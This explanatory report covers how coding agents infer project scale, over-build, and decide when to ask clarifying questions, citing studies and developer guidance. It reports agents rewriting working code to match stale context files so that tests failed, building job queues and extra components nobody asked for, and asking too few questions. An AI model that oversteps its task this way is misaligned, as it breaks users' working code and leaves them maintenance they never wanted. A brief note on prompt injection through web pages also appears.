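Suppose the organiser opens an empty folder and types, "Please make a sign-up page for our singers this season. I have a free hosting account." The request doesn't mention the 40 members. The table starts with the same invented probabilities as the earlier arithmetic and updates them by Bayes' rule after each clue. The middle columns give the chance, also invented, of seeing the clue in a project of each size.

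| Clue | If small | If medium | If large | Updated belief (small / medium / large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 20% / 30% / 50% |
| Empty folder | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 39% / 29% / 32% |
| Free hosting plan | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 76% / 19% / 5% |
| The word "season" | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 90% / 9% / 1% |

The empty folder is only weak evidence that the project is small, because large projects also start with one. The hosting plan is the strongest of the three clues. Together, they make the agent about as confident that the project is small as "40 members" did alone.

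That confidence is too high if the clues overlap. Projects of every size tend to start in an empty folder on a free plan, so an agent that has already seen the empty folder should give the free plan less weight. If 30% of large projects and 40% of medium ones use a free plan on their first day, the final estimate is 78% small, 16% medium and 6% large.

The clues suggest a small project, but they also leave open questions that affect the design. The agent can infer from "this season" when the singers will sign up, but the choir will presumably have another season next year and may want the page again. Some free hosting plans also erase a program's local files whenever it restarts. On such a plan, the choir would lose every sign-up kept in a single database file, so the agent would need to use a small hosted database instead.

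### A profile the user can correct

An agent can write down what it has inferred before it builds anything. Each entry should say whether the user told the agent the fact, the agent observed it, or the agent assumed it. For the request above, the profile might look like this:

| Entry | Working value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 20–100 singers and one organiser | Assumed from "our singers" |
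| Data | Names, email addresses and phone numbers; no payments | Assumed from "sign-up page" |
| If it fails | Somebody signs up late, and the organiser sorts it out | Assumed |
| Lifetime | One season | Assumed from "this season" |
| Maintainer | The organiser, who doesn't program | Assumed from the wording |
| Budget | Nothing beyond the free plan | Assumed from "free hosting account" |
| Where it runs | A free hosting account | Told |
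| Existing code | None | Observed |

Below it, the agent would add one line saying what it therefore plans to build: "I'll build one web app with one database and a password for the organiser, without a job queue, cache or role system."

Six of the eight entries are assumptions, even though the project seemed fairly clear. The budget entry is easy to mislabel, because the organiser said that they have a free account but not that they would refuse to pay five dollars a month. The most important assumption is probably the one about data. If this is a children's choir, the form may collect parents' numbers and notes about allergies, and the page would need stricter protection even with only 40 members. Whether the agent should stop and ask about an entry depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong guess would be.

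The labels matter more if the agent saves the profile in a context file, because agents tend to treat anything in that file as an order. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the context file specified one convention, such as `print`, and all the existing code used another, such as a logging library. They then had Claude Code and Codex add a feature to each project.

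The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Xu and Wu attribute the preference for the file to how harnesses deliver the two sources. The context file reaches the model as an instruction, while code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of the agent.

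If an agent writes "40 users" in the file without marking it as an assumption, later agents will probably treat the guess as the organiser's instruction. "Assumed on 3 September: about 40 users" is easier to question. The date matters because people rarely update these files. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that developers at 27 companies never changed 73.8% of their AI configuration files after first saving them.

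### What model developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both expect their models to infer things users leave out. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to the user's underlying goals and unstated standards. Anthropic uses the document in training to shape the model's habits directly.

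An agent building the choir page would leave out the password if it read the request too literally, or add a newsletter if it read it too liberally. But "unstated standards" can also justify too much, because a model that learned its standards from professional software could count a job queue among them. The principle therefore only helps if the model checks whose standards apply.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model working as an agent should "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) also tells the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and lists staying within bounds as one way to limit the damage from mistakes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update, but the main changes listed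 concern other matters, such as conversations with teenagers and questions with false premises.

Controlling side effects would stop an agent from emailing all the singers during a test or signing the choir up for a paid service. It would do less to prevent over-engineering, since an unneeded plug-in layer has no effect outside the folder and could pass as a detail the model is supposed to fill in. Stating the profile would help with both problems, because the organiser could see which details the agent had filled in and why.

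### Product decisions that the code doesn't show

The most favourable evidence for giving agents more context comes from *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (Dillon and Varanasi, 2026). Dillon and Varanasi work for Brief, whose product stores a company's decisions and passes them to coding agents. They had Claude Code add eight features to a small analytics website, three times each with Brief and three times each without it. Each feature involved decisions that the company behind the website had supposedly already made, such as a rule that every data export must leave an audit record. Claude Code earned 19 of 41 points for following these decisions without Brief, and 39 with it.

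Whether the agent followed a decision depended a lot on whether it could see that decision in the code. By the paper's classification, Claude Code on its own followed 8 of 11 visible decisions, 2 of 6 partly visible ones, and neither of the 2 invisible ones. This fits the idea that agents can't follow decisions they can't find, but two invisible decisions are a very small sample.

The comparison also favoured Brief in several ways. Dillon and Varanasi wrote the decisions themselves, chose ones that an agent would probably miss, and loaded them into Brief. The agent with Brief also wrote a detailed specification before coding and could consult Brief as it worked. Dillon and Varanasi acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the specification from that of the context. Time limits may have mattered too, since Claude Code alone had five minutes per task and used about that long on average,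 while the version with Brief had 30 minutes.

More context also led to more code, with 3,068 added lines compared with 1,276. For a dark-mode switch that had to remember the user's choice, Claude Code alone wrote 41 lines and stored the choice in the browser. With Brief, it wrote 368 lines, including a database change, a new server route and 86 tests. Some of the extra code followed from the company's rules, but Brief also supplied notes about competitors and typical customers, which can suggest features as well as limits.

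The agent built for a company with auditors and business partners because the context described one, so the result doesn't mean that context causes over-engineering. A choir's context would describe a much smaller project, but the benchmark didn't include a small project.

### Context files

Ordinary context files have less effect on whether agents succeed. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and increased costs by up to 19%. Files the agents generated themselves lowered the success rate by 2 points, which could also be chance, and increased costs by 23%.

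The files changed how the agents worked. Agents used the Python tool `uv` an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With a context file, they also ran more tests and read more of the project. Because a context file can create extra work, Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what the project doesn't already show, such as unusual conventions or requirements for security and speed.

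*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear gain, on 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without the context file and 55.6% with it, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. With so few tasks, a real difference of 10 points could easily go undetected. Khatri also looked at runs that had nearly passed and found mistakes in design or detail that a fact about the project wouldn't have prevented.

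A warning about slow tests did seem to change how Claude Code worked. One project's context file said that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it. The result comes from a handful of tasks, but it resembles the robot experiment, in which students planned less work once they saw how long each feature took.

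The studies disagree on efficiency. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) found that across 124 pull requests, the median run with a context file was about 29% shorter and produced about 17% less output. Gloaguen's team measured total cost, which includes reading the file, so the two results don't directly conflict. But their agents also took more steps with the files, which is harder to reconcile with shorter runs.

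The largest reported gain in success may be partly noise. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code seven kinds of rule file on 58 tasks that it solved only some of the time. It solved 50% without rules and 57–64% with them. Random rules did as well as carefully chosen ones, and rules for the wrong kind of programming did slightly better than rules for the right kind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any set of rules makes the agent more careful. But all seven comparisons use the same run without rules, so an unusually low score in that run would make every rule file look more helpful than it is. In another of their experiments, the agent solved 60% of the same tasks without rules.

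In that study, the researchers started with 18 rules and removed one at a time, and one finding bears directly on over-building. Removing "do not refactor unrelated code" lowered the success rate by 20 points, the largest effect of any rule. Removing an instruction to handle edge cases seemed to raise it. With 18 rules and 35 tasks, a 20-point difference could still turn up by chance.

Context files might affect code quality even where they don't affect test results. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied open-source projects whose first AI tool was a coding agent. After the projects adopted it, code complexity rose 53% in those without committed AI configuration and 27% in those with it. The researchers point out that the files may not be the cause, since careful teams may both write context files and keep their code simple.

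None of these studies tests whether a line such as "40 members, one organiser, one season" makes an agent build less. Gloaguen's team had a model rewrite every task as a precise description of about 200 words, which left the agents little to infer. Context files may not contain such lines, since a file can describe every folder in a project without mentioning who uses the program. Nearly two-thirds of the 25,532 rules that Zhang's team collected were about the particular project, but the example they give is where to find an access key. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers rarely specified security or performance.

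### Novices with serious projects

An agent that infers a project's scale from the user's writing style can make serious mistakes. Someone who types "make me a thing to keep track of my clients" may be a dog walker or a therapist. If the agent assumes from the casual wording that the project is trivial, it may leave a therapist's notes unprotected, and the therapist is less likely than a programmer to notice.

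The wording of a user's request is decent evidence of who will maintain the program, but poor evidence of what data it will hold or what happens if it fails. The agent should infer those from the program's purpose. For a novice, the agent should use fewer separate programs and explain them more plainly, but keep the same protections it would give an expert. Technical wording can also lead an agent to over-build, as may have happened with the Greenhouse hobby site.

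Researchers could check for this bias by asking an agent for the same client tracker in casual and in technical language, saying both times that it will hold therapy notes. If the casual version lacked access control more often, the agent would be judging the stakes by the user's vocabulary. Repeating the test without mentioning therapy would show how much the agent assumes.

### Projects that are already over-built

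Existing code can mislead an agent in the other direction. Suppose an agent added a job queue to the choir page in January. In March, an agent in a new session finds the queue, infers that the page handles heavy traffic, and adds a monitoring system. The profile would mark the queue as "observed", although it reflects only the first agent's guess. Dillon and Varanasi warn that agents copy whatever patterns they find, including components that the team has abandoned.

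The agent can look for evidence outside the code's design. If the commit history shows that the queue was added on the first afternoon along with everything else, and the member table has 43 rows, the queue is weak evidence of what the choir needs. The organiser can also write in the context file that the queue is left over and that new features shouldn't use it. That line might well work, since agents in Xu and Wu's experiment nearly always followed the file over the code. However, the experiment tested small conventions, not whole designs.

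The remedy that Xu and Wu propose for outdated files would make this worse. They added a sentence to the user's instructions telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the agents stopped rewriting working code. This helps when the file is out of date, but if the file says "keep this small" and the code has a queue, a cache and three user roles, the same sentence tells the agent to follow the code.

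Sometimes the agent should use what the project already has. If confirmation emails already go through the queue, sending rehearsal reminders another way would leave the organiser with two email systems to maintain. The agent can send the reminders through the existing queue without extending it, and mention in a sentence that a choir this size could manage without a queue.

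## When a question to the user is worth its cost

The profile of the choir page contained six assumptions, and an agent could turn each into a question. Most organisers would find six questions tiresome, and some of the answers wouldn't change what the agent builds. The agent can use the value of information to choose which to ask, weighing the burden of each question on the user against the harm a wrong guess would do.

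### The choir page in hours

Suppose the project is either small or large, and take these invented figures for the organiser's time. If the agent builds the small version and the project turns out to be large, the organiser spends 10 hours replacing it. If the agent builds the large version and the project turns out to be small, the organiser spends 4 hours keeping the extra programs running. A question takes 0.25 hours of the organiser's time, which covers reading it, finding the answer and getting back to other work.

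| What the agent does | Expected cost if it is 70% sure the project is small | Expected cost if it is 98% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Builds small without asking | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 | 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 |
| Builds large without asking | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | 0.98 × 4 = 3.92 |
| Asks, then builds what fits | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the agent is 70% sure the project is small, its best guess without asking is still the large build, with an expected loss of 2.8 hours. Asking reduces that to 0.25 hours. At 98%, the small build has an expected loss of 0.2 hours, which is less than the time the question takes, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

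Over-building can therefore be rational when the agent is uncertain. In this example, building too small does two and a half times as much harm as building too large, so the large version is the better choice unless the agent is more than about 71% sure that the project is small. An agent that was 70% sure and couldn't ask the user would be right to build the job queue, even if it had no bad habits from training. If it could ask, its mistake would be building the queue without asking first.

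Suppose the small version is easy to extend, and an agent can upgrade it in 2 hours if the project turns out to be large. At 70%, the small build's expected extra time falls to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 hours, well below the large build's. Asking still saves time, but only 0.35 hours instead of 2.55. The agent can also skip the question once it is 87.5% sure that the project is small, compared with 97.5% when there is no quick upgrade. Choices that are easy to reverse therefore reduce both the need to ask and the temptation to over-build. The clues in the earlier example, such as the free hosting plan, left the agent between 78% and 90% sure, a range that includes the 87.5% threshold.

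An agent may not need to ask even about a choice that can't be reversed, such as putting the singers' details online without a password. The details are almost certainly private and a password takes only a few minutes to add, so the agent should add one without asking. A question would save those minutes only in the unlikely case that the organiser said the details could be public.

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on when the organiser will see it. An organiser who has just typed the request can probably answer in a minute, so asking is worthwhile even if the agent is 98% sure of its guess. But if they start the agent in the evening and find a question the next morning, they have lost a night's work.

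The organiser's answer can also be wrong. If it is right nine times out of ten, the agent that starts at 70% still has an expected loss of 0.58 hours after asking. The answer is then worth about 2.2 hours instead of 2.8, which is still far more than the time lost by asking.

### Acting, asking or waiting

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied this reasoning to everyday software in 1999. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, an assistant for the email and calendar program Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated how likely they were to want an appointment. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

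Horvitz scores each option by averaging its value if the user wants the service and its value if they don't, weighted by the probability of each case. Doing nothing scores best when the user is unlikely to want the service, and acting scores best when they very likely want it, because asking first would slow them down. In between, asking usually scores best because a needless question annoys the user less than an unwanted action.

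In the choir example, "acting" would mean building the large version. Without a quick upgrade, the agent should build small if the chance of a large project is below 2.5%, build large if it is above about 94%, and ask the user if it is in between. The 2-hour upgrade raises the lower limit to 12.5%.

Horvitz's limits also depend on the user's situation. LookOut should need more confidence before acting when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action does more harm then, and less confidence when the user is in a hurry, because doing nothing does more harm. Horvitz also measured how long people looked at an email before opening the calendar themselves, and had LookOut wait longer before acting when the message was long.

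When software is uncertain, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't determine which day a meeting was on, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. A small, working choir page is a similar compromise, since the organiser can see what is missing and ask for it.

### Estimating what an answer is worth

LookOut had only one service to offer, and Horvitz trained its estimates on about 1,000 emails. A coding agent has far more options and usually no such data about its user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, therefore had the language model make the estimates itself. The model lists the things the user might want and gives each a probability. For each possible question, it predicts the answers and works out how its probabilities would change after each one. The value of the question is then:

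(average expected utility of the best action after the answer) − (expected utility of the best action now)

The agent asks its most valuable question if the value exceeds the cost of asking, and otherwise acts. Dong and colleagues tested this rule on medical diagnosis, flight choices, online shopping and an animal guessing game. They compared it with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model reported a set level of confidence. The rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It also asked more questions when a correct answer was worth ten times as much, while a fixed confidence level doesn't adjust for the stakes.

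The rule did worse when the penalty for each question was higher. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. This may be because the model's probabilities weren't always accurate, which led it to overestimate the value of the answers. None of the tasks involved writing code, and Dong and colleagues supplied the possible actions in advance. An agent in an empty folder would first have to come up with the small version itself.

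*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) scores an agent's questions without relying on the model's own estimates. Its tasks are optimisation problems, so a program can calculate how much worse the plan could be if the agent never learns a particular fact. Some facts in the tasks make no difference to the best plan, and an agent shouldn't ask about those. But in a coding project, nobody can calculate so exactly how much trouble an unneeded job queue will cause.

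For code, *CONTRA* (2026) uses a simpler test, which is whether the answer would change what the program does. The paper reports that models left to decide when to ask often miss necessary questions, while ClarifyGPT, an older method, asks many unnecessary ones. ClarifyGPT has a model write several programs and asks a question when they behave differently. Of the methods compared on a benchmark of ambiguous programming problems, CONTRA had the best F1 score, which penalises both missed and unnecessary questions.

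This kind of test could easily miss the most useful question in the choir's case, because the small page and the over-built one look the same to a singer signing up.

### Whether agents notice that something is missing

An agent can only weigh whether to ask a question if it notices that information is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rewrote each task as a vague summary, and six models were given either the summary or the full text. The models could ask questions of a simulated user, also GPT-4o, that had the full text.

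With no instruction about questions, the models almost never asked any. The researchers then told them either that they could ask if anything was unclear (the neutral instruction) or that asking was critical to success (the strong instruction). In the table, "missed" is the share of vague tasks where the model asked nothing, and "needless" is the share of fully specified tasks where it asked a question.

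| Model | Neutral: missed | Neutral: needless | Strong: missed | Strong: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Strong encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything but made DeepSeek ask less. Only Claude Sonnet 4 got both error rates below 20%. A blanket instruction to ask questions is therefore imprecise, at least with models of that age.

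The answers helped a lot when the models got them. In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask questions, and all six solved more of the vague tasks, by up to 74% in relative terms. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full text, and Llama reached 54% of its own.

Asking more questions didn't reliably bring more useful information. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per task and Qwen about six, but by the researchers' measure, both got nearly the same amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen and DeepSeek asked questions right away, including some about details that were in the code. Some of DeepSeek's questions were so technical that the person who reported the bug probably couldn't have answered them.

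Newer models may do better, but the test was also easy in some ways. The simulated user never lost patience, and the summaries were obviously vague. A request for a choir page, by contrast, can seem complete because it specifies what to build, even though it leaves out how many people the page is for.

*RealSWE* (2026) examines which missing details matter most. It recommends stating the desired behaviour when asking for a bug fix and the motivation when asking for a new feature. If the user leaves either out, the agent can ask for it or try to infer it. The paper tested DeepSeek and MiMo models, not the strongest models available. Still, asking about motivation is promising. For example, if a user wants a feature for their choir "so that I can stop keeping a paper list", the agent can infer that the choir is probably small.

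### Questions before a new project

Two newer benchmarks are closer to the choir's situation, because the agent builds a whole program from a vague request. For *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote detailed specifications of 480 open-source projects and cut each one to a request about 4% as long. Agents could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions, and the user answered only from a list of the removed details.

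The six models used 71–95% of the questions they were allowed and recovered 44–74% of the hidden details. Between 20% and 29% of their questions matched none of these details. That range overstates how many questions were wasted, because a sensible question can be about something else. The hidden details were about interfaces, unusual cases and architecture, so an agent that asked how many people would use the program might well have got no useful reply.

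A model also has to use the answers it gets. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most test cases, 38.2%. GPT-5.5 recovered more of the hidden details but passed slightly fewer. On a subset of 50 smaller projects, Peng and colleagues also added a list of all the hidden answers to the vague request at the start. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original specification, so they apparently had trouble organising the answers or using them.

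Asking many questions didn't keep the programs small either. Claude Opus 4.8 asked about 13 questions per project, yet its projects had nearly ten times as many lines as the originals. A few very large projects could explain that figure, because on the 50 smaller ones it wrote less than half as much code as the original developers.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent could question a simulated client who knew the full requirements, and it decided when it had asked enough. A job passed only if the program passed every acceptance test. The researchers compared four arrangements with two of the smaller models.

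| What the agent could learn | GPT-5.6 Luna: jobs passed | GLM-5.3 Flash: jobs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the request and files | 6% | 5% |
| Answers to questions asked during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Answers to questions asked before coding | 49% | 39% |
| The full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

The jump from 6% to 49% probably exaggerates how much questions help in practice. The tests require the program to start in a particular way and return its results in a particular format, and an agent that never asks can easily get these wrong. A real client might have accepted any reasonable format.

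The agents stopped asking questions too early, even with a patient client and no question limit. Across the nine models in the main comparison, agents typically stopped when they had full details of only 34–54% of the hidden requirements. The best of the nine, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the jobs.

The most useful result for a new project is that both models did much better when they finished asking questions before they wrote any code. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent that asks as it goes may confuse its old assumptions with the newer answers. Human clients also tend to explain themselves early. In the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements that clients added after the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. For the choir page, the agent chooses the database and the number of separate programs first, and these are awkward to change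 later, so it should ask about scale at the beginning.

A client paying $4,000 has good reason to answer a dozen questions, but the choir's organiser, who has a free hosting account and wants the page by the weekend, might tolerate two.

None of these benchmarks would reward an agent for asking how many singers there are, because a sign-up page built for 40,000 people also works for 40. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), for example, removes or obscures three to five critical facts in each task and gives the agent a tool for asking a human about them. As in the other coding benchmarks, these facts matter because the program is likely to fail without them.

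### Why models ask too little

Training can easily teach a model not to ask the user questions. Suppose it has a 70% chance of satisfying the user if it guesses and a 95% chance if it asks first. If developers score only the next reply, guessing scores 0.70 on average and asking scores zero, because a question contains no working code. If they score the result at the end of the conversation and deduct 0.05 for the question, asking scores 0.90 on average.

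Training on automatic tests has the same effect, since there is usually no user to answer questions. People who compare two replies side by side may also prefer a finished program to a question. The experiments are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Qwen 3 Coder fixed bugs about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on the standard benchmark but asked nothing under any of the three instructions in the detection test, so a general lack of coding ability doesn't explain its failure to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call for training that rewards more than completing the task.

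*CollabLLM* (2025) has a simulated user continue the conversation after the model's reply, and bases the reward on how that conversation turns out. A question that looks unhelpful on its own can then score well if it leads to a better program. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) notes that this reward takes account of the amount of text as well as task completion, so a long series of questions can reduce it.

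*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) scores a model partly on how much effort its questions take to answer. The model gets a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions are easy to answer. It loses 0.1 for each question that takes moderate effort and 0.5 for each that takes a lot. If finishing the task is worth 1 point, a moderate question is worth asking only when it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. This is the same comparison as in the choir example, except that the developers set the penalties in advance for every user.

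Worked examples can also teach a model to ask. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) trained a model on programming problems that needed clarification. The model then asked questions in 64% of cases on a benchmark of deliberately unclear problems, and the paper rated 52% as good, more than double the rate for the comparison models. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of information affect success on software tasks and which questions users can answer, and bases the training reward on both.

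These methods could help with over-engineering only if the reward penalizes it. A simulated user who just wants working code has no reason to prefer the small choir page, but one who also has to keep the program running would score the conversation lower whenever the agent built a queue without asking.

### OpenAI's advice on questions

Developers can also use instructions to change how often a model asks questions. In 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* offered a sample instruction that began "Do not ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions". The agent was to choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed with it, and document it for the user after finishing. The stated reason was that the agent could always adjust later.

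OpenAI presented this instruction not to ask questions as one way to control how eager the agent is, not as a rule for every project. But other samples on the same sheet ask for "modular and reusable" components and tell the agent to work out what makes a "world-class" web app. An organiser who pasted in all three would be asking for a large build and forbidding the agent to ask the question that might prevent it.

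OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* still favours continuing without asking, but with more conditions. Its sample instructions tell the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them. The model should stop for clarification only if the scope changes significantly, it can't continue, the user has to make a decision, or the next step is destructive or can't be undone. OpenAI also warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, so the advice is partly meant to stop it from pausing too often.

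The word "reversible" is a real improvement, because "you can always adjust later" is true of a small choir page that an agent can extend in 2 hours, but not of a leaked member list. Stating the assumption also works as a question that takes very little of the organiser's time, since they have to reply only if the assumption is wrong. This works only if the agent states the assumption before doing the work and the organiser reads it. If the organiser learns afterwards that the agent assumed 10,000 users, the agent has already built the queue.

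OpenAI's newer guide also describes a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. This avoids most of the delay. In SWE-Clar, agents did much worse when they mixed questions with coding, which is some reason for caution. However, those agents could go on building things that would have to be redone after the next answer, and the comparison covered only two smaller models. On the choir page, the agent could write the confirmation email while it waited, but the database depends on the answer. A small project may not have much work that can safely go ahead.

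### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions of everyday Claude Code use and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software vendor, reports that on the most complex tasks the agent asked a question in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, but Anthropic's text doesn't include these figures.

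Anthropic also had Claude sort the agent's reasons for stopping. The most common, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 21% of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% were to get missing passwords or access, and 11% were to get approval.

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but warns that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it starts, may also affect the numbers. An agent that asks more on complex tasks may still not ask when the answer matters. A choir page is easy to program, so an agent that asks only when the work is hard would ask very little about it, even though it could choose a build that is far from the right one.

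Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that users made around 70% of the planning decisions in about 400,000 sessions, such as what to do and which approach to take. They made only 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write and in which language. Adding a job queue could be either kind of decision, but an organiser who has never heard of job queues will leave it to the agent.

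A typical session had about four turns, so even one question takes up a noticeable part of the conversation. Questions may help beginners most. Anthropic found firm evidence of success in 15% of sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 28–33% where the user seemed to have at least intermediate knowledge. Novices are less likely to mention the facts an agent needs, and less likely to notice when it has guessed wrong. They also need questions they can answer without knowing how software works.

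## How to ask: findings from requirements interviews

People who commission software, like the choir's organiser, usually know their own work well but don't know much about software. Requirements engineers have spent decades studying how an analyst can find out the facts a design depends on by interviewing the customer before anyone writes code.

### Why people leave out what matters

Tacit knowledge usually means knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. Requirements engineers use the term more broadly. In *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016) apply it to anything relevant that a customer knows but doesn't pass on, for whatever reason. In 34 interviews, 18 people described software they would like to have. Eleven were experts in fields such as medicine and art history, and seven were software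 engineers. Ferrari conducted every interview, and the team collected 232 remarks that Ferrari had found unclear or had misunderstood.

The art historian wanted a system that used photographs from specialised archives to work out who painted a picture. Ferrari asked whether the photographs were JPEG or TIFF files. The historian asked whether that was important, then said that no digital archive existed. Many of the photographs were on paper. The historian had known this but hadn't thought it relevant to the software.

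The choir's organiser could easily do the same. They may know that half the singers are children, or that the free hosting account belongs to last year's organiser, without seeing what either fact has to do with a sign-up page.

Customers also leave out the purpose of what they ask for. One wanted an app to show when the next bus would arrive and where the bus was. Ferrari couldn't see the point of the second feature until the customer explained that they would take other transport if the bus was stuck in traffic.

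Even a direct statement of the purpose can be wrong at first, and asking for examples can expose the error. A physician wanted software to help family doctors identify diseases from skin symptoms, and said the aim was to reduce unnecessary visits to dermatologists. Ferrari asked for typical cases, and the physician described doctors prescribing the wrong drug. When Ferrari pointed out the mismatch, the physician hesitated for ten seconds, then decided that the main aim was to help doctors recognise when a disease could be severe.

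Some misunderstandings stay hidden because both people think they agree. A customer asked for a baby swing whose movement could change, and Ferrari assumed this meant its speed. The customer meant its direction, which became clear only when they later described the controls. An agent that starts building after one message misses clarifications that would come up later in the conversation.

Ferrari and colleagues warn that their study wasn't rigorous, and the same person asked the questions and noticed the ambiguities. Still, the difference between the two groups of customers makes sense. With experts from other fields, 61% of the unclear remarks led to a fact about the expert's field and 15% to a requirement for the software. With software engineers, the figures were 12% and 59%. An agent talking to the choir's organiser should therefore expect the missing facts to be mostly about the choir.

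Gaps can also arise because recalling some facts makes related ones harder to recall. Appan and Browne (2010) found this effect, called retrieval-induced forgetting, in requirements work, both in the short term and over a longer period. If an agent first discusses the wording of the confirmation email, the organiser may be less likely to remember that a few singers have no email address. This is a reason to ask the most important question first.

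### Questions that create requirements

Suppose the agent asks, "Do you want role-based access?" The organiser may not know what that means but may say yes anyway, because it sounds responsible and agreeing is easy. The agent then has an explicit request for a role system, so building one wouldn't count as scope creep.

An agent can ask the organiser, "Who will use this, and what happens if it is down for a day?" This question doesn't propose a feature for the organiser to agree to. They might reply that it's for the singers and that people would just mention the problem at rehearsal. The agent can then work out that the page doesn't need a role system or a job queue.

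Users can also give less accurate requirements after an analyst tells them something false. Appan and Browne (2012) found this in an experiment, where the loss of accuracy was greater in interviews than in surveys. They attribute it to the misinformation effect, in which people recall what somebody told them afterwards instead of what they originally knew. An agent could cause the same problem by writing "Since your section leaders will need their own logins" to a choir that has no section leaders.

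The experiment tested leading questions that contained false statements, so it doesn't directly show that a question without one, such as "Do you want role-based access?", would distort the answer. Consumers choosing features for a digital device picked 20 of the 25 available, which is more direct evidence that people accept what they are offered.

*LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) includes part of an interview that shows how such a requirement could arise. A chatbot built on GPT-4o asks a student, who is playing the owner of three ski resorts, whether data should synchronise between the resorts in near real time or only periodically. The student would like real time but gives no reason. The chatbot didn't necessarily create the requirement, because the student's brief may have called for it. But the chatbot could have found out whether the resorts needed it by asking what would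 happen if one resort saw another's bookings an hour late.

Donald Gause and Gerald Weinberg, who wrote about requirements in the 1980s, recommended opening with context-free questions. These ask about a project's purpose and users before anyone discusses a solution, and they suit almost any project. An agent can often replace a question about a feature with one about the choir:

| Question about a feature | Question about the choir |
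|---|---|
| "Do you want role-based access?" | "Who besides you needs to see the list?" |
| "Should the list update in real time?" | "What would happen if the list were an hour old?" |
| "Do you want automatic backups?" | "What would you do if the list disappeared?" |
| "Does it need to scale?" | "How many people signed up last season?" |

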